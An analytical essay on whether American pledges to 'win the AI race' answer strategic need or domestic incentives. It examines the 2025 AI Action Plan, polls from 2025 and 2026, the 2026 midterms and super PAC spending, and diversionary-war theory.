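# Domestic Political Incentives Behind National Commitments to Win the AI Race

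## What have governments promised, and how can a domestic motive be recognised?

The AI race is the idea that states, chiefly the United States and China, are competing for a decisive lead in artificial intelligence. Politicians have talked this way for about a decade. In autumn 2016, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, warned a Senate hearing against ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia, according to Mollenkamp's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*. Two years later, Xi Jinping told a study session that China must take the high ground in AI's core technologies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

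Since January 2025 the American government has gone beyond warnings and promised to win the AI race. The promise may be a response to a danger abroad, but it may also bring the politicians who make it votes, money and a united party. These two motives are hard to tell apart, partly because the promise is so vague.

### The promise of July 2025

In Washington on 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump said that America had started the AI race and promised to win it. "I'm here today to declare that America is going to win it", he said, according to the White House website. VOV World reported that he also said American policy would from then on be to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI.

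Trump was speaking mainly to the industry. The hosts of the event, "Winning the AI Race", were All-In, a podcast run by venture capitalists, and Hill and Valley, a coalition of legislators and technology investors (Fortune, 2025). One of the podcast's presenters, David Sacks, was also Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In the transcript, Roll Call's *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders* (2025), Trump opens by greeting "tech leaders and luminaries" and thanks Sacks for organising the summit. The official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2025), lists the people he mentioned, including the heads of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. It also lists tariffs, illegal immigration and transgender athletes among his subjects, so this was also an ordinary political speech.

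The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published the same month, sets out the details in a programme for federal agencies. Its signatories were Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and Marco Rubio, who signed as national security adviser. They wrote that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, that it is "imperative" for America and its allies to win, and that the plan is a "roadmap to victory". Their reason was that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The programme has three parts: faster innovation, largely by removing regulation; data centres, chip factories and the power to run them; and diplomacy, which here means selling American AI to allies while tightening export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China.

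Much of this is concrete. For instance, the White House's science office is to ask businesses which federal rules hinder them, and the budget office is to have agencies consider a state's AI laws when they award AI-related funding. Trump also signed three executive orders on the day of the speech, on building data centres faster, exporting American AI, and keeping the models that the government uses ideologically neutral.

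Nobody defined winning. In 1961, President Kennedy committed the country to a specific result and deadline, as The Cipher Brief pointed out shortly before the Plan appeared: landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home safely by the end of the decade. The Plan's introduction invokes the space race but sets no date and no measure of victory. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* described the contest as having "no clear prize or finish line".

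Officials have defined winning in several ways. Before the speech, Sacks had said on his podcast that he would define it as the whole world consolidating around "the American tech stack", meaning American chips, models and applications, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). At a panel in Pittsburgh, he said that if American companies held, say, 80% of the market in five years, "it means we won", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. In remarks that MeriTalk reported, the 80% was instead a share of global computing power. The two measures could differ, since a country could supply most of the world's chips and still lose users to a rival's free models. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said in September 2025 that "the metric is market share". He suggested counting the tokens (small units of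 text) that models process, though Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) noted that Chinese usage would be hard to count. A year later Trump's formula was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

Such vagueness lets a leader announce victory whenever it suits him, since nobody can show that he fell short. But it also means he never reaches a point where the job is clearly done and the country can ease off.

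### Slogans, rules and obligations

A public commitment is a leader's open promise to follow a course of action or achieve a result, and others can later judge the leader by it. People use the word "commitment" for things of very different strength.

"America is going to win" is a slogan. Trump can drop it by no longer repeating it or by quietly changing what winning means. Voters might punish him, but he wouldn't have to follow any formal procedure, and nobody would lose a payment they were already receiving.

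Undoing a rule or a budget takes an official act. In January 2025, Trump signed an order making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Axios, 2025). A president who wanted to reverse that policy would have to sign a new order, agencies would have to rewrite their rules again, and companies that had planned around the old rules would complain. Spending is even harder to reverse, because Congress has to vote on it and because contractors, workers and districts come to depend on it.

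Even so, policy can be easy to change where only the executive branch is involved. Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety on his first day back in office. His administration later scrapped Biden's AI Diffusion Framework, a set of January 2025 rules on who in the world could get advanced computing power. Legislation is harder to pass. Congress removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's 2025 budget bill, and the administration then sought a similar effect through federal funding, as Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, observes in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025).

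Under a treaty or an enforceable contract, a government that changes its mind must get the other party's consent, pay a penalty or openly break the law. No ally or court can hold the United States to its promise to win the AI race in this way. Legally, the 2025 commitment was a slogan backed by executive orders, and a president can undo most of it by signing a new order.

Trump quickly revoked Biden's AI orders but kept the aim of American leadership in AI. The legal ease of reversing a commitment is therefore a poor guide to whether a president will reverse it.

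### Why motives mix

A strategic need is a reason for a policy that would hold regardless of who governed or what was happening in domestic politics. For example, if a rival's AI could disable American defences, any president would have to respond. A domestic incentive is a gain in votes, money, party unity or time in office that a leader gets from a policy, whatever its effect abroad.

A prestige technology falls between the two. A state pursues it partly for the standing it gives the state or its leader, beyond its practical use. The label fits AI only in part, because AI has plenty of practical use, but it fits the word "dominance" rather well. Chilukuri sees a tension between calling publicly for dominance and asking allies to build on American technology, since foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies. A quieter word would have been better for winning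 those customers. One explanation for choosing "dominance" is that it was meant for readers at home.

Most decisions serve several purposes at once. Faster permits for data centres add computing power that the country might need against China. They also create construction jobs and please investors, and no president has to say which of these he had in mind. Other items in the Plan are hard to explain by rivalry with China at all, such as the recommendation to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's voluntary guide to AI risk.

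Members of Congress use the same premise to support largely unrelated policies. Mollenkamp's examples from January 2026 include a Republican committee chairman who invoked the race while promoting a bill to waive environmental requirements for mineral refineries, and another Republican who wanted more coal. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, invoked it to demand tighter limits on chip sales. Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney, told Mollenkamp that the competition is real but that the story of a race is "used to unlock" measures that need evaluating on their own merits. That seems right. If beating China can justify coal, deregulation and export limits, each politician's choice among them must depend on something else.

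A politician's sincerity is weak evidence against a domestic motive. People readily come to believe what it is in their interest to believe, and a politician can be honest about a threat that is also politically useful.

### Five tests

Nobody can observe a motive directly, so the best an outsider can do is look for situations where strategic need and domestic incentive predict different behaviour. Five such situations are useful here, though each can mislead.

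By definition, a strategic need does not depend on who is in office, so a promise that answers one should survive a change of government. The aim of the American promise did survive. In January 2025, days before leaving office, Vice President Kamala Harris called it "imperative that the United States remain the global leader on AI" (Harris, 2025). That same month, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Jake Sullivan, Biden's departing national security adviser, spoke of an AI arms race that either China or America would win. Six months later, Trump's Plan also used the word "imperative". Biden's method, which included safety reporting by AI companies, did not survive. The aim's survival shows that it does not belong to one leader or party, but does not rule out domestic motives, because both parties may face similar voters and lobbying from the same companies.

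Another check is whether officials give the same reason in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces an account by journalists who dealt with Biden's senior staff. They wrote that whatever these officials said in public, every background conversation "came back to China". This counts against the idea that race talk is only a show for voters, since the officials were blunter in private. But an official briefing a reporter is still trying to persuade someone, and minutes or recordings, which would be better evidence, usually stay closed for decades. For China, even accounts of private briefings are missing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that deliberation in Beijing is opaque and that scholars have to infer intent from public messaging and successive revisions of the rules. Even candid private remarks show only what officials believe, and those beliefs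 may be wrong.

The most informative test is probably whether a government pursues victory in the AI race even when doing so hurts companies, donors or voters it depends on. If it gives way each time, the need to win was less pressing than it claimed. This test is hard to apply because experts disagree about which policies help a country win. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that selling American chips to China improves Chinese models, while Krishnan answers that the sales take revenue from Huawei, China's own chipmaker. As long as both positions are arguable, a decision to sell could be either a concession to business or a sincere attempt to win.

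Timing can also be evidence of a domestic motive. Diversion means confronting or blaming a foreign rival to relieve political trouble at home, and if it explains the promises, they should cluster when leaders are weak. Trump signed his first AI order three days after his inauguration, when he was not politically weak, but his statement in capital letters came in September 2026, less than two months before midterm elections. Two dates are too few to settle the question, which would require counting the promises made in good times as well as bad. Even then, a cluster could mislead, because a real foreign threat can both weaken a leader and call for a response. Promises that politicians repeat every week will not cluster at all, and Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, complained in January 2026 that the line about winning the race had become "commonplace".

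Finally, one can ask who gains from a policy. The White House published a collection of the technology industry's praise for the Plan, preserved by the American Presidency Project, in which Nvidia's Jensen Huang names President Trump as America's "unique advantage". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes large technology companies promoting the race through newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings. But companies can also profit from and promote a policy that the country really needs, as shipyards do when a navy needs ships. Knowing who gains helps an investigator decide where to look, but it is good evidence of a domestic motive mainly when the same policy also fails the test of sacrifice.

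### Is it a race at all?

When the Plan came out, The Hill found that outside observers generally thought the administration wasn't overstating the race or the importance of winning it. Scholars have been less willing to call it a race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI has no finish line and that knowledge in the field leaks too quickly for a lead to last. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model only four months after OpenAI released its first in September 2024. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five separate races, including one to innovate and another to use AI in the economy.

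The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a race has a defined end state, which is why "there is no GDP race". The only end state they find for AI is a system so capable that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, and they did not think that states were yet racing towards that. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. By this definition of a race, it looks odd that the White House measures success by market share, which firms compete for in any industry, when the urgency comes from a military contest.

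"Arms race" is a stricter term. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) tested it against a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Wallace required abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more comparable rivals, above 10% a year and sometimes 20 to 25%, compared with a normal rate of 4 to 5%. Scharre accepted that the United States and China were arguably comparable rivals, but the spending fell far short of that threshold. One estimate for fiscal year 2020 put American defence research on AI at $5 billion, about 0.7% of a defence budget of more than $700 billion, so even doubling it would have raised the total by less than 1%. Those numbers are old, and Scharre claimed only that there was no arms race at the time. He still thought the competition was dangerous, because fear of falling behind could push militaries to field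 systems before testing them properly.

Wallace's definition also requires that the spending result from the rivalry itself "and not from domestic forces exogenous to this rivalry". This condition matters more here than the percentages, because anyone who uses "arms race" in his sense is already claiming that the motive was strategic, and so cannot cite the arms race as proof of that motive.

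## Do voters want their country to win the AI race?

Polls from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many Americans would like their country to lead in AI, but that most neither want fast AI development nor care more about beating China than about the drawbacks for themselves. The simplest domestic explanation for Trump's promise to win the AI race is that voters wanted it, but this would require most Americans to hold at least one of those two views.

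### Too fast for most people

In a poll conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Among Republicans, the president's own party, 54% thought it was too fast, compared with 76% of Democrats. Only 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI. The pollsters interviewed 2,140 adults from NORC's randomly sampled panel, online and by telephone, and the margin of error was 2.9 points.

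Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports how the same people rated six possible aims for the government's AI policy. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so of protecting workers. Smaller majorities said so of limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half gave the same weight to innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, which ranked last. Republicans cared more about competing with China than Democrats did. One respondent, a science teacher in Utah, objected to the reasoning that "they're doing it, so we have to do it."

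Most Americans would like their country to lead in AI, but for many of them the preference is mild. In June, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. According to Pew's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important. Gallup found that 79% considered it important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries, which is close to Pew's 77% when the "somewhat important" group is included.

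Few Americans think their country is winning the AI race. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was ahead in developing AI and 12% thought America was. On the day Pew published this, Trump told an audience in Washington "We're leading China", as Seth reported in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (2026). Only 17% of Republicans in the survey agreed with him. A leader can't get much credit for a lead that most of his party doesn't believe in, though some people who think China is ahead may want him to catch up.

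Nearly all these surveys came after Trump's July 2025 promise to win the AI race. They can show whether voters reward the promise now, but not what his advisers believed about voters when he made it.

### How the question shapes the answer

Other polls from September 2026 look more favourable to racing. Politico surveyed more than 2,000 adults, and 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet they split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk, according to a summary quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026).

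The two questions measure different things, however. "Is AI developing too fast?" mentions no downside to slowing down, and a respondent can say yes while assuming that everyone, China included, would slow down together. "Should we slow down even if we fall behind?" includes a downside and implies that China would keep going. Someone may think AI is developing too fast and still oppose slowing down alone.

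Support for restricting AI depends as much on the measure proposed as on its drawbacks. In the same Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing its development, as Landymore reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Support was much higher for a milder measure. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of adults favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, though the question did not mention a rival country.

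Even polls that mention China don't always present the choice fairly. In December 2025, eight in ten voters told Fox News they preferred a careful approach to AI that would manage the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). But "careful" sounds prudent, and voters could choose it without accepting that China would win. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research included that risk in its question, and a majority still chose stricter rules even if America might lose its lead, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). Most voters therefore seem willing to risk some of the lead for stricter rules, but voters are divided over an outright halt.

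The New York Times and Siena College instead asked which party voters trusted more on AI. Republicans led by 42% to 40%, which is within the margin of error (Rothschild, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, 2026). AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. Democrats led by 7 points on the economy and 8 on the cost of living.

Other pollsters got different results within weeks, which makes it harder to read this as a small reward for the promise to win. Democrats led on AI by 42% to 29% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), and Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also gave them a significant advantage. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans, and 39% said neither party could do a good job.

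The polls probably differ largely because some made it easier than others to avoid choosing. The share of respondents who picked neither party was 18% in the Times/Siena poll, 29% in Quinnipiac's, and more than half in AP-NORC's. People with no firm view will name their usual party if a pollster presses them, and will decline to choose if the poll makes that easy. Neither party had a clear advantage on the issue in September, and a two-point lead is poor evidence that the public wants to race.

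### Trump's own voters

A president depends more on his own supporters than on the average adult. Politico's *Poll* (2026), from May, divides people who voted for Trump in 2024 into those who identify with his MAGA movement and those who don't. Respondents chose between developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards, and making sure it was safe and well regulated, even if China developed it faster. MAGA voters split evenly, 42% to 42%, while 54% of the other Trump voters chose safety. This wording is probably the fairest in any of these polls, because each option includes a drawback.

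Few of these voters wanted the deregulation that the White House justifies by citing the AI race. Only 13% of Trump's voters thought the federal government should stay out of regulating AI and leave it to the market. Dean Ball, the lead author of the AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters by and large weren't persuaded that no regulation was best. He also thought they didn't want to shut AI down, which fits the milder answers that other pollsters got.

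By September, after several heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown, Trump's voters leaned slightly towards a pause. Landymore reports that 44% of them favoured one and 40% favoured continuing for the sake of the benefits, compared with 58% and 28% of Kamala Harris's voters. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters that month, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation and 18% put innovation first. The document names no sponsor. Its question didn't mention China, so the 73% is a poor guide to how many would give up the lead. Many of these Republicans like Trump for reasons other than his AI policy, since 77% approved of him as president but only 40% approved of the policy. Most of the rest were unsure about it (42%) rather than opposed.

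### Preferences and votes

A preference matters to a politician only if it leads some people to change their vote or to turn out. Most Americans could want slower AI development and still choose a candidate based on petrol prices.

*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,554 adults from July 2026. Voters most wanted candidates to talk about economic issues, by a wide margin, and many specifically mentioned prices. People also worried about AI, with 49% very concerned about its role in the economy, compared with 56% about petrol prices and 54% about electricity prices. But 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy, so they had no obvious way to express that worry through their vote.

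Pew's figures measure concern, which isn't quite the same as a reason for voting. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll that came closer by asking 1,502 registered voters which issues they cared about. AI ranked last of 13, though half of the same voters said it was moving too fast. The poll's client was a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York legislator who made AI safety his cause, so he had reason to hope AI would rank higher.

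Quinnipiac, by contrast, found that 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. But the candidates were hypothetical, so respondents did not have to weigh AI policy against a candidate's party or positions on taxes and abortion, as they would in a real election.

If voters rank AI so low, a president's promise to win the race would not gain or lose many votes on its own. That changes when AI becomes part of an issue voters rank highly, as it did in 2026 with electricity bills.

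### Data centres on the ballot

Competing in the AI race requires data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models. In a May Gallup survey cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), seven in ten Americans opposed having one in their own community. Opponents complained of higher electricity bills, strained water supplies and tax breaks for rich companies. Trump defended the projects and wrote in August that communities should refuse them only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

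On 3 November, voters approved 40 of the 41 ballot measures to restrict data centres, as Arria reported in *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all of which Republicans had long held, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

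The ballot measures are the cleanest electoral evidence because people could vote on data centres without also voting for a party. But opponents presumably put measures on the ballot where they expected to win, so the fact that they won 40 out of 41 overstates national opposition. People's views also depend on the alternatives. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), by the advocacy group AIPI, found that support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% once voters could choose standards instead, although only 6% wanted to allow data centres with no AI rules. And a person who votes against a data centre nearby may be happy for America to beat China with data centres built elsewhere. Still, the measures show that voters will resist living next to data centres, which are a large part of what winning requires.

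### Republicans who broke with Trump

Some Republican candidates evidently thought Trump's position would lose them votes. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) describes several of them. Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a slowdown in AI development so the government could catch up, and for a one-year moratorium on new data centres in his state. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored a bill to make data centres pay for the utilities they use. In Texas, Ken Paxton campaigned on his lawsuits against social media companies and on limiting chatbots' contact with minors, though he took no position on the larger safety risks.

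All three lost. Their losses don't show that breaking with Trump on AI hurt them, since candidates tend to distance themselves from a president when they are already in trouble. Their opponents also offered voters as much of a break with Trump on AI, or more. Abdul El-Sayed, who beat Rogers, wanted a new federal agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence. He argued that Rogers would do whatever Trump wanted, which a candidate from Trump's party could not easily rebut. Sherrod Brown, who beat Husted, ran an advertisement accusing him of giving away $2.5 billion to outside corporations and billionaires in connection with a huge data centre in Ohio.

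The candidates' behaviour is better evidence of public opinion than their election results. Politicians in close elections have strong reasons to find out what voters want, and these politicians moved away from the policy of winning the AI race at full speed. They would have embraced that policy if the public had been demanding it.

### What the super PACs bought

AI companies and their investors used super PACs to influence the election. These American political groups may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker that Stan cites in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

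Most of the money came from two rival networks, each with one arm that supports Republicans and one that supports Democrats. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

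Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight in June, in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not clearly gain an ally.

Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive race in the general election. It spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million there, depending on the count, to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted cryptocurrency and AI money together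 and found that the industries' side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the next morning.

The pro-safety network had a mixed record as well. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, who lost to Manny Rutinel, the sponsor of a state AI law. In Alabama it spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques, a Republican, win his primary, but he then lost to the sitting Democrat. These results seem to reflect a bad year for Republicans more than what voters thought of either network's view of AI.

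Both networks' television and digital advertisements also largely avoided AI, as Curi observed in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026). By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). It's hard to treat an election as a test of AI policy when the people who cared most about that policy paid for advertisements about other things. They may well have judged that an openly pro-AI message would lose.

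A few smaller groups did campaign on AI itself. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation, backed El-Sayed and spent $612,000 against the Republican Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Its side won both races. Two wins in a Democratic year are weak evidence, but they at least suggest AI did not repel voters as a campaign subject.

### How much AI had to do with the result

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms. They took at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to the Associated Press figures in Franzen (2026), *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Several journalists attributed the result partly to AI. Lavelle and Gearino (2026), in *Democrats Seize Congress, Statehouses in Referendum on the Economy*, attributed voters' anger to high prices, corruption and the spread of data centres.

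Newsweek went further and argued that the lawmakers most enthusiastic about AI were the most likely to lose. It had scored every member of Congress from sceptic to booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication were boosters. But Republicans in Congress lean on average towards supporting data centres, while Democrats lean against them, so any election that goes badly for Republicans will unseat many boosters. To show that these Republicans lost because of their enthusiasm for AI, one would have to compare them with less enthusiastic Republicans who ran in equally difficult districts.

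There were plenty of other reasons for a Republican defeat. A president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and Trump's approval was 34% in both Pew's July survey and Quinnipiac's September survey. In July, 42% of voters told Pew they thought of their vote as a vote against Trump, and 22% as a vote for him. The Times/Siena poll also showed a clear Democratic lead in September. In *Democrats gaining advantage ahead of midterms as Trump's ratings sink*, Hurley and Schmidt (2026) attributed that lead largely to frustration over the economy.

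Polls from September also suggest that the argument over AI safety barely changed how people meant to vote. The news widely covered warnings about AI in the middle of the month, and Trump publicly dismissed them. In Quinnipiac's polls, the Democratic lead for the House was 11 points on 10 September and 12 points on 29 September.

Data centres probably had more effect on the election. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against them, so they presumably had some reason to think the message worked. But these advertisements were also about bills and favours for the rich. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told Newsweek that the election "was about costs and corruption", with data centres as an example of both. Most likely, data centres added to Republican losses in some states, and Democrats would have done well without the issue.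 There is little sign that the promise to beat China won Republicans any seats.

### Who likes the promise

Some voters do value American leadership in AI. In Pew's June survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over thought it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. So did 50% of men and 36% of women, and 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. The Republicans' small lead on AI in the Times/Siena poll came from similar groups. The party led by 14 points among men and by 15 among voters aged 45 to 64, but trailed by 32 among the youngest voters.

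Many of these people vote Republican anyway. The promise to win the AI race may please them and give them another reason to turn out, but it is unlikely to bring in many new voters. It doesn't unite the base either, since MAGA voters split evenly when they had to weigh speed against safety. Voters might still punish a president for breaking the promise, even if making it won him no support. Survey questions about policy priorities can't show whether they would.

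Promising to win the AI race is likely to appeal more to donors than to voters. Most voters care only a little about AI and have many other concerns, whereas the people who gave the super PAC Leading the Future tens of millions of dollars care about AI policy at every election. The super PAC asked for light regulation rather than victory over China, but Trump's main public argument against regulation is that it would help China, so the promise to win supports their case. Companies also lobby the government directly between elections. A politician who makes the promise can therefore please rich supporters without losing many votes, though that may change if someone proposes a data centre in a town where he needs to win.

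## Do leaders in trouble at home turn against foreign rivals?

A promise to beat China could help a president even if few people vote on the basis of AI policy, because a quarrel with a rival may draw attention away from prices or scandals at home. Political scientists have studied such diversion for decades, mostly by asking whether unpopular leaders start wars. Such leaders seem to do so rarely. The evidence is somewhat better that presidents criticise rivals more when the economy is bad. This finding is more relevant to AI, since a leader can promise to win the AI race without sending anyone to fight.

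### Why a foreign quarrel might help

Murray (2017), in *The "Rally-'Round-the-Flag" Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force*, traces the idea behind diversionary theory to William Graham Sumner, who wrote in 1906 that "the exigencies of war with outsiders are what make peace inside". When outsiders threaten a group, its members identify with it more strongly and put aside some of their disagreements. In a country, the leader represents the group, so people who normally dislike him may support him during a foreign crisis. This short-lived rise in approval is called the rally effect. An unpopular leader who knows about it has a reason to provoke a crisis.

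A leader can also blame a foreign rival for his own failed policies at home. Chiozza and Goemans call this the scapegoat hypothesis in *Peace through Insecurity*. It works only if voters find the accusation plausible. A president can blame China for a closed factory more easily than for corruption in his own cabinet.

Both explanations depend on voters responding as the leader hopes. A third, which political scientists call "gambling for resurrection", depends only on the leader expecting to lose office anyway. Peace Science Digest explains that such a leader has little to lose from defeat abroad, while a victory might keep him in office.

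One can write the gamble as an inequality. The leader should act if

q·s + (1 − q)·f > p

where q is the chance that the confrontation succeeds, s is his chance of keeping office after a success, f is his chance after a failure, and p is his chance if he does nothing.

Suppose a weak leader has a 10% chance of keeping office if he does nothing. He is considering a confrontation with a 30% chance of success. Success would raise his chance of keeping office to 60%, and failure would lower it to 5%. If he acts, his overall chance is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 21.5%, roughly double what it was, even though the confrontation will probably fail. A secure leader considering the same confrontation has an 85% chance of keeping office if he does nothing, 95% if he acts and succeeds, and 40% if he acts and fails. Acting would lower his overall chance to 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 56.5%, so he is better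 off doing nothing.

Acting and waiting are equally good when q, the chance of success, equals (p − f)/(s − f). That is about 9% for the weak leader and 82% for the secure one. The numbers are invented, but they show why desperation might make a leader reckless, because the weak leader has only five points to lose while the secure leader has 45.

However, the answer depends heavily on f. If the secure leader were popular enough to keep an 80% chance of survival after a failure, he would need only a 33% chance of success. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Randolph Siverson argued similarly in 1995 that leaders tend to start wars when they are secure enough to survive losing them. Under the same inequality, either the weak or the secure leader can be the more dangerous one, depending on the numbers, and only evidence about real leaders can show which.

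### How much approval a crisis brings

Dramatic events abroad seem to raise American presidents' approval much less than early studies suggested. Those studies typically found a rise of 5 to 7 points after a crisis or other such event, which made diversion look worthwhile. But the researchers had picked well-known events, and people tend to remember the crises that moved opinion. When later researchers took their cases from lists that others had compiled independently, most of the effect disappeared.

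Murray reports several of these later results. Lian and Oneal (1993) examined every major American deployment of force short of combat from 1950 to 1984 and found an average change in approval of zero. Even well-publicised deployments during crises added only 2 to 3 points. Oneal and Bryan (1995) found an average gain of 1.4 points across 41 crises. Baker and Oneal (2001) found a gain of about 3.5 points for military disputes that arose during a crisis when the country wasn't already at war, and concluded that a president could not expect more than 5 points even in the best circumstances. A rally of 3.5 points would have raised Trump's approval from the 34% that Pew found in July 2026 to 37.5%.

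Large rallies require an enormous event. Baker and Oneal found that only full-scale wars, about 2% of their cases, consistently produced them. The attacks of 11 September 2001 also produced one. A president who starts a war to get a rally takes a risk he can't control, because casualties later erode his support.

Smaller crises don't reliably raise a president's approval. Approval fell after North Korea captured an American ship and its crew, but rose after Cambodia did the same a few years later. The political scientist Richard Brody attributed the difference to how much criticism of the president people heard. At the start of a crisis, the president controls most of the information, and opposition politicians often keep quiet or offer vague support. Journalists then have little criticism to report, and some of the public concludes that he is doing well. If the opposition keeps attacking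 him, his approval may not rise.

This also helps explain why rallies fade. After a severe shock, people think of themselves first as members of the nation, and opposition politicians fear that criticism will look disloyal. As the threat recedes, people return to party loyalties and criticism resumes. Even a wartime rally may not last until the next election. George H. W. Bush won the Gulf War in February 1991 and lost the presidential election twenty months later.

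Voters might see through a president who starts a crisis shortly before an election. Michael Colaresi argued in 2007 that people are less likely to rally if they have reason to suspect the president's motives, for example because he is losing popularity, facing a scandal or nearing an election. Those are also the times when he would most want a rally. Suppose this suspicion means that success raises the weak leader's chance of survival to only 15%, instead of 60%. The gamble then needs a 50% chance of success to be worth taking, rather than 9%.

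### Do weak leaders start more fights?

The book *Diversionary War* notes that most American presidents since the Second World War, starting with Harry Truman in 1948, have at some point been accused of provoking or escalating a foreign conflict for political gain. Researchers disagree about whether there is a general pattern. According to Murray, some link presidents' use of force to low approval or the election calendar, and others find no such link. A link with a troubled economy appears more consistently, though not in every study. In 1995 Karl DeRouen found a connection with approval but not with the economy, and in 2000 he found the reverse.

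Researchers disagree partly because they count different things. Sending an aircraft carrier towards a foreign coast and starting a war are both uses of force, but they carry very different risks for a president and attract different amounts of attention. Presidents also can't easily start a convincing quarrel in a month when no rival has done anything provocative. A study that ignores these differences in opportunity may miss diversion, or mistake a response to a real provocation for it.

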